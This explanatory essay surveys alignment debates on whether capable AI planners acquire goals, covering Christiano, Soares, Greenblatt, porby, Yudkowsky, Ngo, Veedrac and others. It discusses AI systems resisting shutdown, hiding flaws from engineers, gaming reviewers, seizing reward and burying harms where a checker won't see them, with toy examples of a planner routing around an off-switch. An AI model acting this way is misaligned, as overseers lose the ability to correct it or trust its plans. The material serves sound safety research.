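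Christiano also thought the evidence available in 2023 already counted against Soares's view. AI systems were completing longer and longer tasks, and they didn't appear to want things in the sense that matters for AI risk, so people who had expected this ability and wanting to arrive together should have changed their minds somewhat. He asked Soares to name a task that no AI would manage before it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing the same post after AI had sped up research tenfold. He found Soares's example of a book series with foreshadowing unconvincing, because a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then add hints.

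Another participant answered with a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere. Developers would train a model only on data from before about 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. The model would pass if it came up with an indirect answer, such as telling the machines to work out what people would want if they knew more. Passing would show unusually original thinking, but a model that passed could still plan for whatever goal the next user gave it. The test therefore doesn't answer Christiano's question.

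### Two meanings of "wants"

Christiano's main charge is that Soares's argument equivocates. He reconstructs it as two steps:

1. If an AI system completes a long task, then by definition it wanted to complete it.
2. If an AI system wants something, it will undermine its operators' tests and safety measures.

The first step is true if "wants X" means that the system, when asked for X, proposes good ways to get it and adapts them to obstacles. Christiano points out that language models connected to scaffolds already did this in 2023, and nobody disputes it. The second step is plausible only if "wants X" means that the system holds on to X against its operators' wishes. Christiano calls switching from the first meaning to the second a "sleight of hand". If a system wants only what its prompt asks for, operators can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI will cause a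 catastrophe depend on operators being unable to change what the system wants and unable to test for the problem.

The reservoir planner wants a full reservoir in the first sense if it finds a way around a broken pump. It wants one in the second sense only if it does something like hide the crack from the engineers, and finding a way around a pump doesn't imply that it would.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that both are cases of wanting. He treats wanting as a spectrum and thinks that suitable prompts, training on human ratings and scaffolds all move a language model further along it. He agreed that arguments about AI risk depend on people failing to notice or control what an AI wants, but he didn't think the definition of "want" should include that failure. A system that wanted whatever its prompt told it to want "would be super safe",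 he wrote, but it would still want things. He proposed settling first whether systems that succeed at long tasks also want things, and then whether people will be able to see and control those wants.

On the second question, much of Kokotajlo's hope rests on the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. If this text faithfully records the model's reasoning, people can read it to see what the model is trying to do. He was already studying how the text might stop being faithful, for example if a model began to use euphemisms when reasoning about its own misbehaviour.

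Kokotajlo's reply saves the definition but weakens Soares's inference that a system that overcomes obstacles will also resist shutdown. If wants can be controllable, a system might be very good at overcoming obstacles and still treat an order to stop as its new goal. Soares then needs a separate argument that powerful systems' wants will be hidden or fixed.

By the end of the exchange the two sides were fairly close. One critic suggested that a better message would be that language-model agents already want things, that people will deploy more of them, and that as they grow more competent it would be increasingly frightening if their wants conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly the pitch he already gave people. The two sides still disagreed about how long the prompt would continue to determine the agents' goals.

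### Asking again at every step

Soares argued that a long task needs a reasoner running throughout, because nobody can write out the full plan beforehand. Greenblatt replied that an operator doesn't need the full plan and can ask the reasoner at each point what a good next action would be. He saw no important difference between asking once and asking many times as events unfold.

In practice, a scaffold would prompt the model repeatedly, each time giving it the objective and a record of events so far. At step *t* the model computes plan(*s*ₜ, *g*), where *s*ₜ is the current situation and *g* is the same written objective every time. The combined system keeps working toward one result because the scaffold keeps supplying *g*. If the operator replaces *g* at step 500 with an instruction to close the project down, a planner that passes the goal-swap test will start planning the closure.

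One participant objected that even a vastly intelligent reasoner couldn't compare every possible future at each step. It would prepare one or a few strategies and answer from those, so its answers at successive steps wouldn't be independent. This is probably true of any competent adviser on a long project, but it doesn't show that the adviser would defend the strategy once the objective changed, since people abandon elaborate plans when a client cancels the order.

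Greenblatt himself raised a harder objection. A reasoner that gives good advice at every step of a long project may need to be able to carry out long projects itself, and the training that gave it this ability might also have made it want long-term results. He thought it was at least unclear whether reasonable ways of training would have this effect, because much depends on what the training rewards.

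### Scoring each hour of a six-month task

Greenblatt described how training with process-based feedback could avoid this. An AI works toward an objective that will take six months. A human reviews an hour of its work and rates the actions by how good they seem for achieving the objective. Six months at 40 hours a week is 1,040 hours, so one project can yield 1,040 scores, while the final result would yield only one. Greenblatt noted that training mostly on long-run results is very expensive in any case.

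He thinks such a system would be far less likely to aim at the six-month result. It would more plausibly aim at a stand-in, such as taking actions that a reviewer would expect to produce that result.

Suppose an AI's goal is to design a cheap water filter and bring it to market. In the third week, the AI could steal a competitor's test data, which would help it in the fifth month. If nobody notices and the filter sells, training on the outcome reinforces the theft along with everything else the AI did. A reviewer scoring the third week's work would probably give the theft a low score, or mark down the hour spent on it because it had no visible purpose. The same applies to secret preparations against shutdown, which take effort now and help the AI only much later.

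How much protection this gives depends on how training combines the ratings. If training scores each hour only by that hour's rating, it will discourage an action that loses one point now, even if the action gains ten points later. If it rewards the total of all 1,040 ratings, the same action gains a net nine points, and the system can raise its total by spending a poorly rated hour gaining influence over its reviewer. The scheme works as intended only if earlier actions get no credit for later ratings. Even then, the system might learn to make an hour of bad work look good to its reviewer.

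Training on local judgements also reduces performance, because a reviewer who can't see the point of an action will give it a low score even if it is brilliant. Greenblatt accepted that someone could consistently believe that AIs trained this way will never achieve long-run results without "immense performance penalties", but he thought the size of the penalty was unclear. It is probably modest where people can recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of, as a reader can often follow a proof they couldn't have found. It is likely to be larger on problems beyond the reviewers' understanding, which include many of the tasks Soares has in mind.

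### Parts and wholes

Greenblatt concluded more generally that people can build systems that achieve long-run goals even though the core components doing the work don't want to achieve any. A calculator, which porby used as an example, is a simple case. An engineer can use one to design a bridge, and nobody thinks the calculator wants the bridge to be built.

Greenblatt thought this was common in companies too. An accountant at a railway company may care only about pleasing her manager this month, yet the company can spend ten years building a line. Another participant replied that any good example of such a company would turn out to have wants inside it, because staff want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs, and the bosses use strong incentives to create a good deal of shared purpose.

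The reply is right that the accountant wants something, but her want concerns her manager. If the board cancels the railway and builds a canal, she will do the accounts for the canal. Greenblatt compared language-model agents to a short-sighted employee whom a manager with longer-term aims keeps redirecting. Humans had written and understood the prompts and scaffolds of the agents of 2023, and could read the intermediate goals in the chain of thought. He concluded that the agents' long-term direction didn't come from the model, the part nobody understands well. He added that this might not hold in future, and that a model inside an agent could still have hidden goals.

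The strongest reply to this argument is that a system may have a worrying want even if the neutral language model inside it has none. porby set out this reply as an exercise in stating the other side's case. The want may belong to the larger system, in which a scaffold keeps asking the model to advance a project. People benefit from systems that are better at removing obstacles, and harder problems give them reason to hand over more of that work. Repeated enough times, this could produce a dangerously powerful system even if nobody ever trained a neural network with goals about the outside world. porby doesn't expect it to go that far, because there are strong pressures against it and many attractive places to stop on the way.

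The reservoir example shows that a planner can be harmless by itself and still be part of a system that resists correction. Suppose a programmer writes "keep the reservoir full" into the scaffold, lets the scaffold repair any fault, and gives the engineers no way to change the instruction. When an engineer switches off a pump, the scaffold reports to the planner that a pump has stopped, and the planner recommends restarting it. The planner would pass any goal-swap test, but the scaffold never swaps the goal, so the system keeps undoing the engineer's work.

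This danger is real, but it is easier to find and correct than a goal hidden in a neural network, because the instruction is a line of text in ordinary software that someone can read and delete. That advantage would shrink if the system could rewrite its own scaffold or block people from reaching it.

### Goal agnosticism

porby's *FAQ* (2023) gives a more exact account of what a neutral part would be. porby calls a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions:

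- If we sample its behaviour at random, there is a negligible chance of finding a dangerously capable optimiser that has preferences about the outside world and resists correction.
- We can't describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. The best description of it is an agent that cares only about which output goes with which input.

"Negligible" here means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic fingerprint, which is far below one in a thousand. To show why the first condition is necessary, porby imagines a machine with a switch that selects either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole meets the second condition, because all its preferences depend on the switch and so none are unconditional. But anyone who selects DevilBot probably won't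 be able to switch back.

A language model is like a switch with a vast number of positions, since its behaviour depends on all the text in its context. porby suggests picturing 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which produces DevilBot. The number is only an illustration, and those odds apply to a position chosen at random. They offer little protection against someone deliberately looking for the bad one.

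The route finder accepts any goal as input, but a system can be goal-agnostic without doing so. A language model that has completed only its first stage of training, for example, just continues text. If the text records a game between strong chess players, the model will tend to continue it with strong moves. We can usefully describe the player it is imitating as having preferences about the board, even though the model itself is only continuing the record.

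#### Why prediction might keep a model neutral

Suppose a model learns to predict games of chess and of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects its predictions for ordinary chess, those predictions get worse, and training weakens the preference there. Training preserves it in antichess, where it improves the predictions, so the preference ends up conditional on the game. porby then adds other games, players of every skill level, all kinds of human writing, computer programs and data from physics experiments. Hardly any preference could improve predictions across all of these. The argument depends on the breadth of the training data, and porby accepts that a perfect predictor of one particular human wouldn't be goal agnostic.

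A neutral predictor also has to differ from a system that *wants* to predict well. In the comments under the *FAQ*, porby explains that a system with that desire would take actions to predict more or better. In the extreme, a system that wanted to perform as much inference as possible would use up the universe to do it. An obvious first step for a language model would be to favour words that make later words easier to predict.

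Ordinary predictive training discourages this. For a text with words x₁ to x_T, the model's penalty is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The penalty for each word is calculated using the real words before it, whatever the model predicted. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to come next, but "yes" usually leads to a more predictable sentence. If the model predicts 50–50, its average penalty for that word is 0.69. If it shifts to 70–30 in favour of "yes", the average rises to 0.78 and the penalties for later words don't fall.

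porby contrasts this with reinforcement learning that awards points for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode. If the model's own words become the text it must predict, it could write "la la la" and get nearly everything right. Such training would permit a desire to predict well, along with the scheming that might serve it. The hourly reviews in Greenblatt's scheme depend on the same feature as word-by-word prediction, since in both cases training gives an action no credit for what it makes possible later.

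The main lesson porby drew was that prediction gives developers a "profoundly constraining and informative target". By late 2023, studying it had made many routes to catastrophe look much less likely to porby than they had in mid-2022.

#### Characters with goals

A neutral predictor can still write as a character who wants things. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, using evidence from language models made by their employer, Anthropic. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters because predicting human writing requires it. In their example story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what both characters want. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. Like Macbeth, whose ambition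 isn't Shakespeare's, the Assistant may then have goals that the model doesn't have.

Some odd behaviour fits this account well. When Anthropic's researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example of a bad goal in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged it. The model more likely supplied the kind of secret that an AI in a story would have. Marks and colleagues also cite work on a model's internal features for traits such as secrecy and sarcasm. These features are active when people in ordinary text show the traits, and when researchers strengthen the features, the Assistant shows the traits too.

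This separation doesn't make the characters safe. porby writes that strong optimisation applied to a character without great care "will probably not end well". The neutrality of the underlying machinery is still useful because it lets developers use the machinery's skill, including its grasp of what people mean, without first giving a powerful optimiser exactly the right goal. porby estimated a roughly 70% chance that such a design could yield strongly superhuman and useful abilities.

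A commenter under the *FAQ* worried that a system might be dangerous because it had no wants. It might be superhuman at inventing nanotechnology but only slightly better than people at care and self-reflection, and cause an irreversible disaster that no part of it had aimed at. porby would class this as accidental misuse, because the people involved would have failed to shape the neutral system into an agent that checks before doing anything drastic. In the same discussion, porby put the chance that AI leads to doom at roughly 30% and attributed 75–80% of that risk to misuse, which includes people turning neutral systems into goal-driven ones.

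### Whether reinforcement learning ends the neutrality

In 2023, Greenblatt and porby both described kinds of training that might undermine their case. Greenblatt thought language-model agents would no longer be safe if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' power came from it rather than from imitating humans or following human-designed scaffolds. porby worried about heavy reinforcement learning with a distant, sparse reward, because many different goals could earn such a reward and nobody would know which one the system had learned.

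The *FAQ* illustrates sparse reward with a simulated two-legged figure that must travel about 100 metres across a virtual landscape. One form of training gives it 100 points for getting there and nothing otherwise. Trained this way, it may flop along like a fish, or exploit a bug in the simulator that launches it sideways at Mach 7. Another scores every movement for resemblance to human walking, energy use and progress, which makes recognisable walking much more likely. porby noted that training on a distant reward alone usually fails, but succeeds more often when it starts from an already very capable model.

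Developers have since moved in that direction. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards had become the new major stage of training that year. In this method, a model attempts problems such as mathematics and coding puzzles, and a program checks its answers. Models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. When the program checks only the final answer, one score covers the whole chain of reasoning, so the training is closer to porby's sparse reward than to predicting each word.

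The models may still be neutral. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In one, the model is like an alien creature wearing a mask, and it plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims beyond simulating it accurately. They are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the character explains. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same work, leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and agency independent of the characters it simulates.

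Marks and colleagues have some evidence that a model's concepts carry over through later training. Tools that pick out those concepts before the training usually still work afterwards. This suggests that the later training mostly selects among characters using concepts the model already has. But a model could use its old concepts to pursue a new goal, and evidence from one amount of reinforcement learning may not hold for much larger amounts.

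The forum version, *The persona selection model*, lists as an open question how far models will remain like characters as reinforcement learning increases, and how anyone would notice if a different kind of agency emerged. One reader thought this especially important and pointed to *AI 2027*, in which training for agency begins to have a significant effect as it overtakes text prediction in computing power used. This suggests that the case for neutral predictors applies best to models whose abilities come mainly from prediction. How much of it holds for systems that companies have trained since 2025 is uncertain.

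### The prediction that systems will want reward

Christiano never claimed that AI systems would remain free of wants. He agreed with Soares that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but made a different prediction about which systems would do so and what they would want. He thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to want one of the following:

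- reward itself
- something that consistently went with reward during training
- something that earning reward consistently helped it to get during training

The barn-painting AI from Yudkowsky and Soares's book might want a high score, or the approving looks that come with one. It might also want something unrelated to barns, and paint them well so that its developers keep using it.

Another participant thought this sounded like a stronger version of Soares's own position. One difference is that Soares links wanting to success at long tasks, while Christiano links it to competence in general. Christiano therefore thinks every new language model provides some evidence about it. He saw no compelling argument that long tasks play a special role, and he thought the intuitions behind that idea were faring badly.

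Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls it a natural hypothesis that a trained system wants reward, because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it takes no unnecessary reasoning. A system that wants reward doesn't have to work out, as one that secretly wanted paperclips would, that scoring well now would help it make paperclips later. But both advantages also apply to related goals that lead a system to do what training selects for, so the case for reward in particular is weaker than the case for something like it.

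Training in varied environments may strengthen the tendency to seek reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a forum post with toy models of how reward-seeking emerges, says it formalises the intuition that diverse training favours habits of thought that work in every environment. Suppose a system trains equally in 100 environments, and a trick that works in only one of them gains one unit of strength when that environment comes up. Reward-seeking also gains one unit there, plus a fraction τ of a unit from each of the other 99. If τ is 0.1, reward-seeking gains 10.9 units for every unit the trick gains. If nothing carries over between environments, τ is 0 and reward-seeking has no advantage. The commenter also notes that thinking explicitly about reward might help a system discover better strategies, so it could improve quickly even if it began badly.

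Christiano's prediction complicates his own test, because a system that wanted reward would pursue X when asked for X and Y when asked for Y, as long as following instructions scored well. It would fill the reservoir for the town and drain it for the engineers. Its desire for reward would show only if it found a way to score well without doing what they asked, such as altering the record of its scores. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that systems seeking reward would plausibly try to seize control of the process that delivers reward.

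## The view that the danger lies in the plan, whatever the planner wants

Soares and Christiano disagree about what a capable planner would want, but Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a powerful enough plan is dangerous even if the planner wants nothing. In his view, the danger comes from the search for a way to reach a difficult outcome. He made this case in September 2021, in a series of text conversations with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Soares moderated the conversations, and Ngo was more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

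Ngo pointed out that the part of the brain that handles sight can recognise an object without pursuing anything, and asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path through time that leads to some outcomes rather than others, so anything that reliably produces good plans is selecting outcomes, however it works inside.

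### A planner for imaginary situations

Ngo then imagined giving a planner a hypothetical situation. For example, it might receive a description of a flooded mine on an invented planet and return a plan for draining it. The plan would work if the mine existed and someone followed it, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. In a later summary, Ngo said that such a system reasons about consequences without using that skill to choose its own actions.

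Yudkowsky granted that this was a coherent thing to build and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training would produce it. Using the comparison with natural selection, he said that developers could reward planning for hypothetical situations and get a system that also cares about the real one. Even if training went well, a plan that would kill the operators in the hypothetical situation might also kill the real ones.

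Finally, Yudkowsky pointed out that someone could enter a description of the real world as the hypothetical situation. The planner would then produce the same plans as the dangerous agent that people had hoped to avoid, without changing internally or starting to care about anything. He concluded that the danger came from "the structure of planning", not from caring about reality.

The doubt about training is a worry about what the system wants, because it depends on the system coming to care about the real world. The last step applies even to a system that cares about nothing, so it is the distinctive part of Yudkowsky's position.

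Soares expected some listeners to object that the hypothetical planner only describes plans, while the dangerous agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. A shell command is an instruction to a computer's operating system, and this one would connect the planner's output to something that acts on it.

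The size of this step depends on the plan, not on what the planner wants. If the plan is computer code, a scaffold can run it with a single line, which an owner in a hurry may be happy to add. If it requires a factory, hundreds of people may have to cooperate, and any of them might ask what the factory is for.

Yudkowsky also compared the planner to a system that drives red cars. Training it to drive red cars very well would give it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. In the same way, a system that can plan for imaginary worlds has nearly everything it needs to plan for ours. The comparison is persuasive about skill, but it leaves open whether the system would ever use that skill to plan for our world.

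### A switch on the map

A planner can avoid being stopped without valuing its own survival. Suppose a planner chooses a robot's route to a loading bay. A route earns 1 point if the robot arrives and loses 0.05 for every step in the plan, whether or not the robot completes them all. A four-step route passes a switch that ends the run half the time, and a six-step route avoids the switch. The expected score is 0.3 for the four-step route and 0.7 for the six-step route, so a planner that maximizes expected score chooses the longer one.

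| Map and scoring rule | Expected score, 4-step route | Expected score, 6-step route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the map; being stopped scores 0 | 0.5 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | Goes round the switch |
| Switch missing from the map | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.70 | Takes the short route |
| Switch on the map; being stopped scores 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.70 | Takes the short route |

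When the switch is on the map and being stopped scores nothing, the planner goes round the switch for the same reason that a route finder goes round a closed road, even though it gets no points for staying on. When the switch is missing from the map, the planner takes the short route by mistake, because it calculates an average score of 0.80 when the true average is only 0.30. When being stopped scores as much as arriving, the planner takes the short route even with the switch on the map.

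This planner would pass the goal-swap test. If the owner chose another loading bay beyond the switch, the planner would plan a route there that also avoided the switch. If the owner made the switch the destination, the planner would send the robot straight to it. The test can therefore show that a system has no fixed goal, but a system that passes may still produce plans that avoid being stopped.

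The planner's choice also depends on how likely the switch is to work. Suppose the switch ends the run with probability *q* and being stopped scores *s*. The short route then has an expected score of (1 − *q*) + *qs* − 0.20, which is more than 0.70 whenever *q*(1 − *s*) is less than 0.10. If the switch works only 5% of the time, the planner takes the short route even when being stopped scores 0. If it works half the time, the planner takes the short route only when being stopped scores more than 0.8.

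A designer can therefore remove the avoidance by changing the map or the scoring rule, but both fixes have problems. A planner that learns more about the building may find the switch. If being stopped scores exactly as much as arriving, the planner gains nothing by using a step to repair a broken switch. If being stopped scores 1.2, the short route's expected score rises to 0.90, and the planner would now choose it over an equally short route with no switch.

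To separate danger from wanting, Yudkowsky asked people to picture an AI that maximises paperclips as "a kind of malfunctioning time machine" instead of a mind. The machine outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world whether or not anyone builds the machine.

The robot example partly supports him. The position of the switch is a fact about the building, and the planner needs no feelings about it. But the planner's choice changes with the map and the scoring rule, even though the building is the same in every row of the table. We have to know what counts as success in the search before we can tell which facts will make its plans dangerous.

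### The share of successful plans that are safe

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, bases his version of the argument on counting plans. Raymond Arnold paraphrased it in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* after a conversation with him. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost everything. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and an acceptable plan has to respect all of them.

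Wentworth thinks the difficulty is finding a powerful plan that is also safe, and this difficulty arises whether a machine carries out the plan or only prints it. He thinks people are mistaken to imagine that if they asked a question-answering system for 100 plans, about half would be reasonable. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 things that people care about, and a successful plan has an even chance of respecting each one, independently of the others. Only about one successful plan in a million would respect all 20.

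One reader of the dialogue imagined asking such a system how to beat a chess grandmaster. A list of good moves leaves some risk that the player will blunder or have a heart attack, so the system tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about his affair and will reveal it if the grandmaster wins, so he loses as gracefully as he can. The system can produce this plan without wanting a victory, as long as it searches for the plan most likely to work and its model of the world includes the grandmaster's private life as well as the board.

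Wentworth's count is a good guide to what a planner will return only if the planner considers successful plans more or less evenly. A language model trained on human writing is more likely to return plans like the ones people write down. If someone asks it how to cure a headache, it suggests rest or a painkiller, because people seldom write down the countless horrible ways to stop a headache as advice. This protection is likely to weaken as tasks get harder, because a plan for something nobody has done can't stay close to what people have written.

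Ngo replied under the dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, and he was willing to suppose that it worked for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure for every task, its structure alone can't show whether it works for curing cancer.

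Another participant suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. On this view, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, while starting a large company is both hard and entangled. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Someone else replied that a company has to sell a real product against strong competitors, and that a system that can work out how to outwit them is close to working out how to outwit people in general. That is a plausible reason to worry about such companies, but nobody in the discussion could say where the threshold was.

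Yudkowsky also accepts that some impressive work could be much safer. He said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem would save the world, he would immediately prioritize building a theorem-prover. Such a system might be superhuman at proofs without being an agent. He considers science more dangerous because it requires the system to form hypotheses about the real world and usually to plan experiments. He thought the danger of an AI that only analyses data it did not help collect would fall somewhere between the two.

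Ngo drew more hope from this range of cases. Evolution shaped humans to survive and seek power but did very little to make them good at science, so he thought a machine might surpass human scientists while remaining comparatively poor at taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how much they can improve one without also improving the other.

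### A text predictor that writes an agent

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac tried to describe a dangerous plan produced by a system with as little agency as possible. The system is a language model with no wants, no memory, and no concept of itself as a particular machine in the real world. Each time it runs, it can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thinking.

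A user asks this model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program. The program prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again to write code for each idea, and runs whatever code it returns. The user reads the program, understands it and decides not to run it.

Veedrac then imagines what might have happened otherwise. The program might have crashed or placed a dozen annoying orders. But one call to the model might have identified that the many copies were badly coordinated and returned code to keep track of the time. Another might have stored the results in a database. The best-organised branch might then have shut down the others and kept improving itself. By the end, a large system is pursuing paperclips, although the model inside it has become no smarter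 and still wants nothing.

On Veedrac's account, the model wrote the program because a program that tries many ideas is a good answer to the question. Training had made the model good at producing answers, and an agent was an effective tool available to it. Being an agent is therefore mainly a way of using power rather than its source. Dogs are agents too, but they don't have the power to take over the world.

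The essay concedes that a person can more easily decline to run the program if the system isn't an agent working to get it run. This matters in the story because the disaster happens only in the version where the user ignores the warning signs. But the user loses this protection if a scaffold runs the code automatically.

In the discussion under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, readers questioned how general the danger was. One pointed out that the answer to a request for an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is just a harmless number on paper. Veedrac replied that this request leaves little room for anything except a number. If someone asked instead for the shortest program that would get the measurement made, the best answer might be dangerous, because a program can affect the world in many more ways.

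Another commenter objected to separating planning from acting, because real agents have to think while they carry out a plan. The commenter thought one line of code would turn a planner into an agent only in the limit of extremely advanced systems. Veedrac answered that the model in the story also produces its steps on demand. It can suggest a good next action given what has happened so far, which is still different from performing the action. Greenblatt described a similar system to argue that the core component can remain neutral, while Veedrac argued that the whole system can be dangerous anyway.

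### A perfect predictor and a villain

To explain the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a purer case, "GPT-∞", which is exactly like OpenAI's language model GPT-3 but infinitely good at continuing text. Someone could give it the opening of a paper that completely solves the alignment problem and ask it to write the rest. This seems safe, since the system only predicts text.

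But someone could also describe the world as it is now and ask what a malevolent superintelligence did next. On the same assumptions, the predictor would get every action right. It must then contain a perfectly accurate model of that superintelligence, and would lack only a connection between the model and something that can act. Alexander thought this was what Yudkowsky meant by one line of code.

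He also noted that this is less bad than many situations involving a superintelligence, because the predictor isn't trying to add the line. He still worried that training might make the connection by accident if using the villain's planning to choose the system's own outputs earned more reward.

The example assumes that prediction works like a search for the best answer. A paper that claims to have completely solved alignment is probably wrong, so an accurate predictor might continue it with plausible mistakes. It might also write a villain with the limitations of villains in human fiction. To get the dangerous plan, the user has to make the predictor treat the villain as superintelligent, and the predictor has to be far more capable than anyone who wrote its training data. If both conditions hold, the predictor contains the plan whether or not it wants the plan's outcome.

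### Training plans to be less hostile

Ngo hoped that developers could train a planner so that only a small part of each plan worked against the people carrying it out. For example, they might let it output only a broad outline, which leaves little room for hidden tricks. He thought the cooperative part of a plan could be much larger than the hostile part, though he didn't think the two differed in kind. He asked whether training could lead a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people.

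Yudkowsky replied that a system designing tiny machines and spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. In a 1,000-hour project, 1% is ten hours, which would be plenty of time for a system smarter than any human to finish the thought. He said that, for safety, the fraction would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought. He also doubted that training could target the hostile part, because the system's own reasoning doesn't separate solving the problem from manipulating people the way people do.

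He joked about short outlines, saying he could already build a very safe planner that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" An outline is useful only if the planner had to do difficult work to find it, and in his view that work is dangerous if it is directed at even slightly the wrong thing. Brevity therefore doesn't make a plan safe. But a short outline leaves the details to people, who can change or abandon them, so it avoids some dangers of a complete set of machine instructions.

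### Checking the plan before anyone acts

The obvious precaution is to read the plan before following it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended this in a later exchange with Yudkowsky about Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo. Shah agreed that powerful plans require the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky fears. But he argued that if a system only states its plans, they can cause extinction only if they are too complicated for the people following them to notice where they lead. He thought there was a fair chance that this and similar measures would keep people safe up to the level of AI intelligence they needed.

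How much intelligence that is depends on the job. Yudkowsky believes that whoever first builds very advanced AI will have to use it for something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. His stock example, which he says he doesn't plan to carry out, is a swarm of tiny machines that melts the world's AI chips. The plan for such a swarm might contain megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no human could check what they were all for. He argued that an AI whose plans were weak enough to be harmless would be about as useful as a rock. But plans can fall between those extremes. A new drug or bridge design can be very valuable even if experts need months to check it.

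Checking a plan also works better when the planner isn't trying to get the reader to approve it. Suppose a farmer asks for a way to kill a crop disease, and the planner finds two plans that would both harm bees. The open plan mentions this harm on its front page. It would work 90% of the time, but the farmer would approve it only 10% of the time. The obscure plan mentions the harm only in a technical appendix. It would work 85% of the time, and the farmer would approve it 80% of the time.

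If the planner scores each plan by whether it will actually end the disease, the open plan gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the obscure plan gets 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The planner picks the obscure plan because it treats the farmer's judgement as an obstacle, just like the robot's switch. If it instead scores each plan by whether it would work once someone carried it out, the farmer's approval no longer affects the score. The open plan then wins by 0.90 to 0.85, and the farmer rejects it after reading about the bees.

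A planner that does not care about the real result therefore has no reason to adapt its plan to defeat the checker. This is the main safety advantage of Ngo's hypothetical planner, which is why Yudkowsky's doubt about training matters. If developers reward plans that people approve, the system may learn to seek approval. Ngo predicted this objection, and Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would still choose its outputs for a consequence, namely that a human presses "approve".

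Even when plans are honest, most of the ones a reader approves can be unsafe if safe plans are rare enough. Suppose a reader approves every safe plan and mistakenly approves 1% of unsafe ones. If half the plans are safe, about 99% of the approved plans will be safe. If only one plan in 1,000 is safe, the figure falls to 9%. A planner that adapts to the reader causes a different problem, because it raises the reader's error rate. If the reader approved half of the unsafe plans, only two-thirds of the approved plans would be safe, even if half of all plans were. Removing the planner's wants keeps the error rate down, but it doesn't address Wentworth's concern, which is that safe plans are rare.

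Asking for more plans can also recreate the problem. If a person rejects plan after plan until one looks acceptable, they and the planner are together searching for a plan that passes inspection. The remaining flaws will be the ones the person can't see, even though the planner wasn't trying to hide them.

### Risks without a wanting planner

If nothing in the system wants anything, several of the most frightening possibilities disappear. The planner won't act between requests, hide its abilities during a test to use them later, or pursue a secret project across its answers to different people. If someone rejects a plan, the planner won't look for another way to get it carried out, and it won't object if its owner switches it off and deletes it.

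Other risks remain even if the planner wants nothing. A malicious person can ask for a plan to build a weapon, and a well-meaning person can ask for a cure but forget to rule out side effects, such as killing bees. A scaffold that executes the plan can carry out steps to avoid shutdown before anyone notices them. The plan may also involve building an agent, which could want things even though the planner does not.

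A plan can cause harm even after it has worked as intended. In one of Veedrac's examples, people ask only for advice on running a paperclip factory, and the model helps them invent self-replicating machines. They fully control the factory, but they now own a machine that could kill everyone if someone sent it the wrong instructions. Refusing to let the model act for itself would not have prevented this.

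These risks call for limits on who can make requests, enough time to check the answers, and control over what a scaffold may execute. These precautions could be enough for a planner that wants nothing. But Steven Byrnes doubts that a system could find a very hard plan unless something agent-like inside it was trying to find one.

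## Would a question-answering system form goals of its own?

A question-answering system, also called an oracle, only outputs answers to questions. Researchers have long proposed oracles as a safer kind of powerful AI, because people would decide what to do with the answers. The proposal would lose much of its appeal if an oracle that could answer very hard questions also had goals that its answers could serve.

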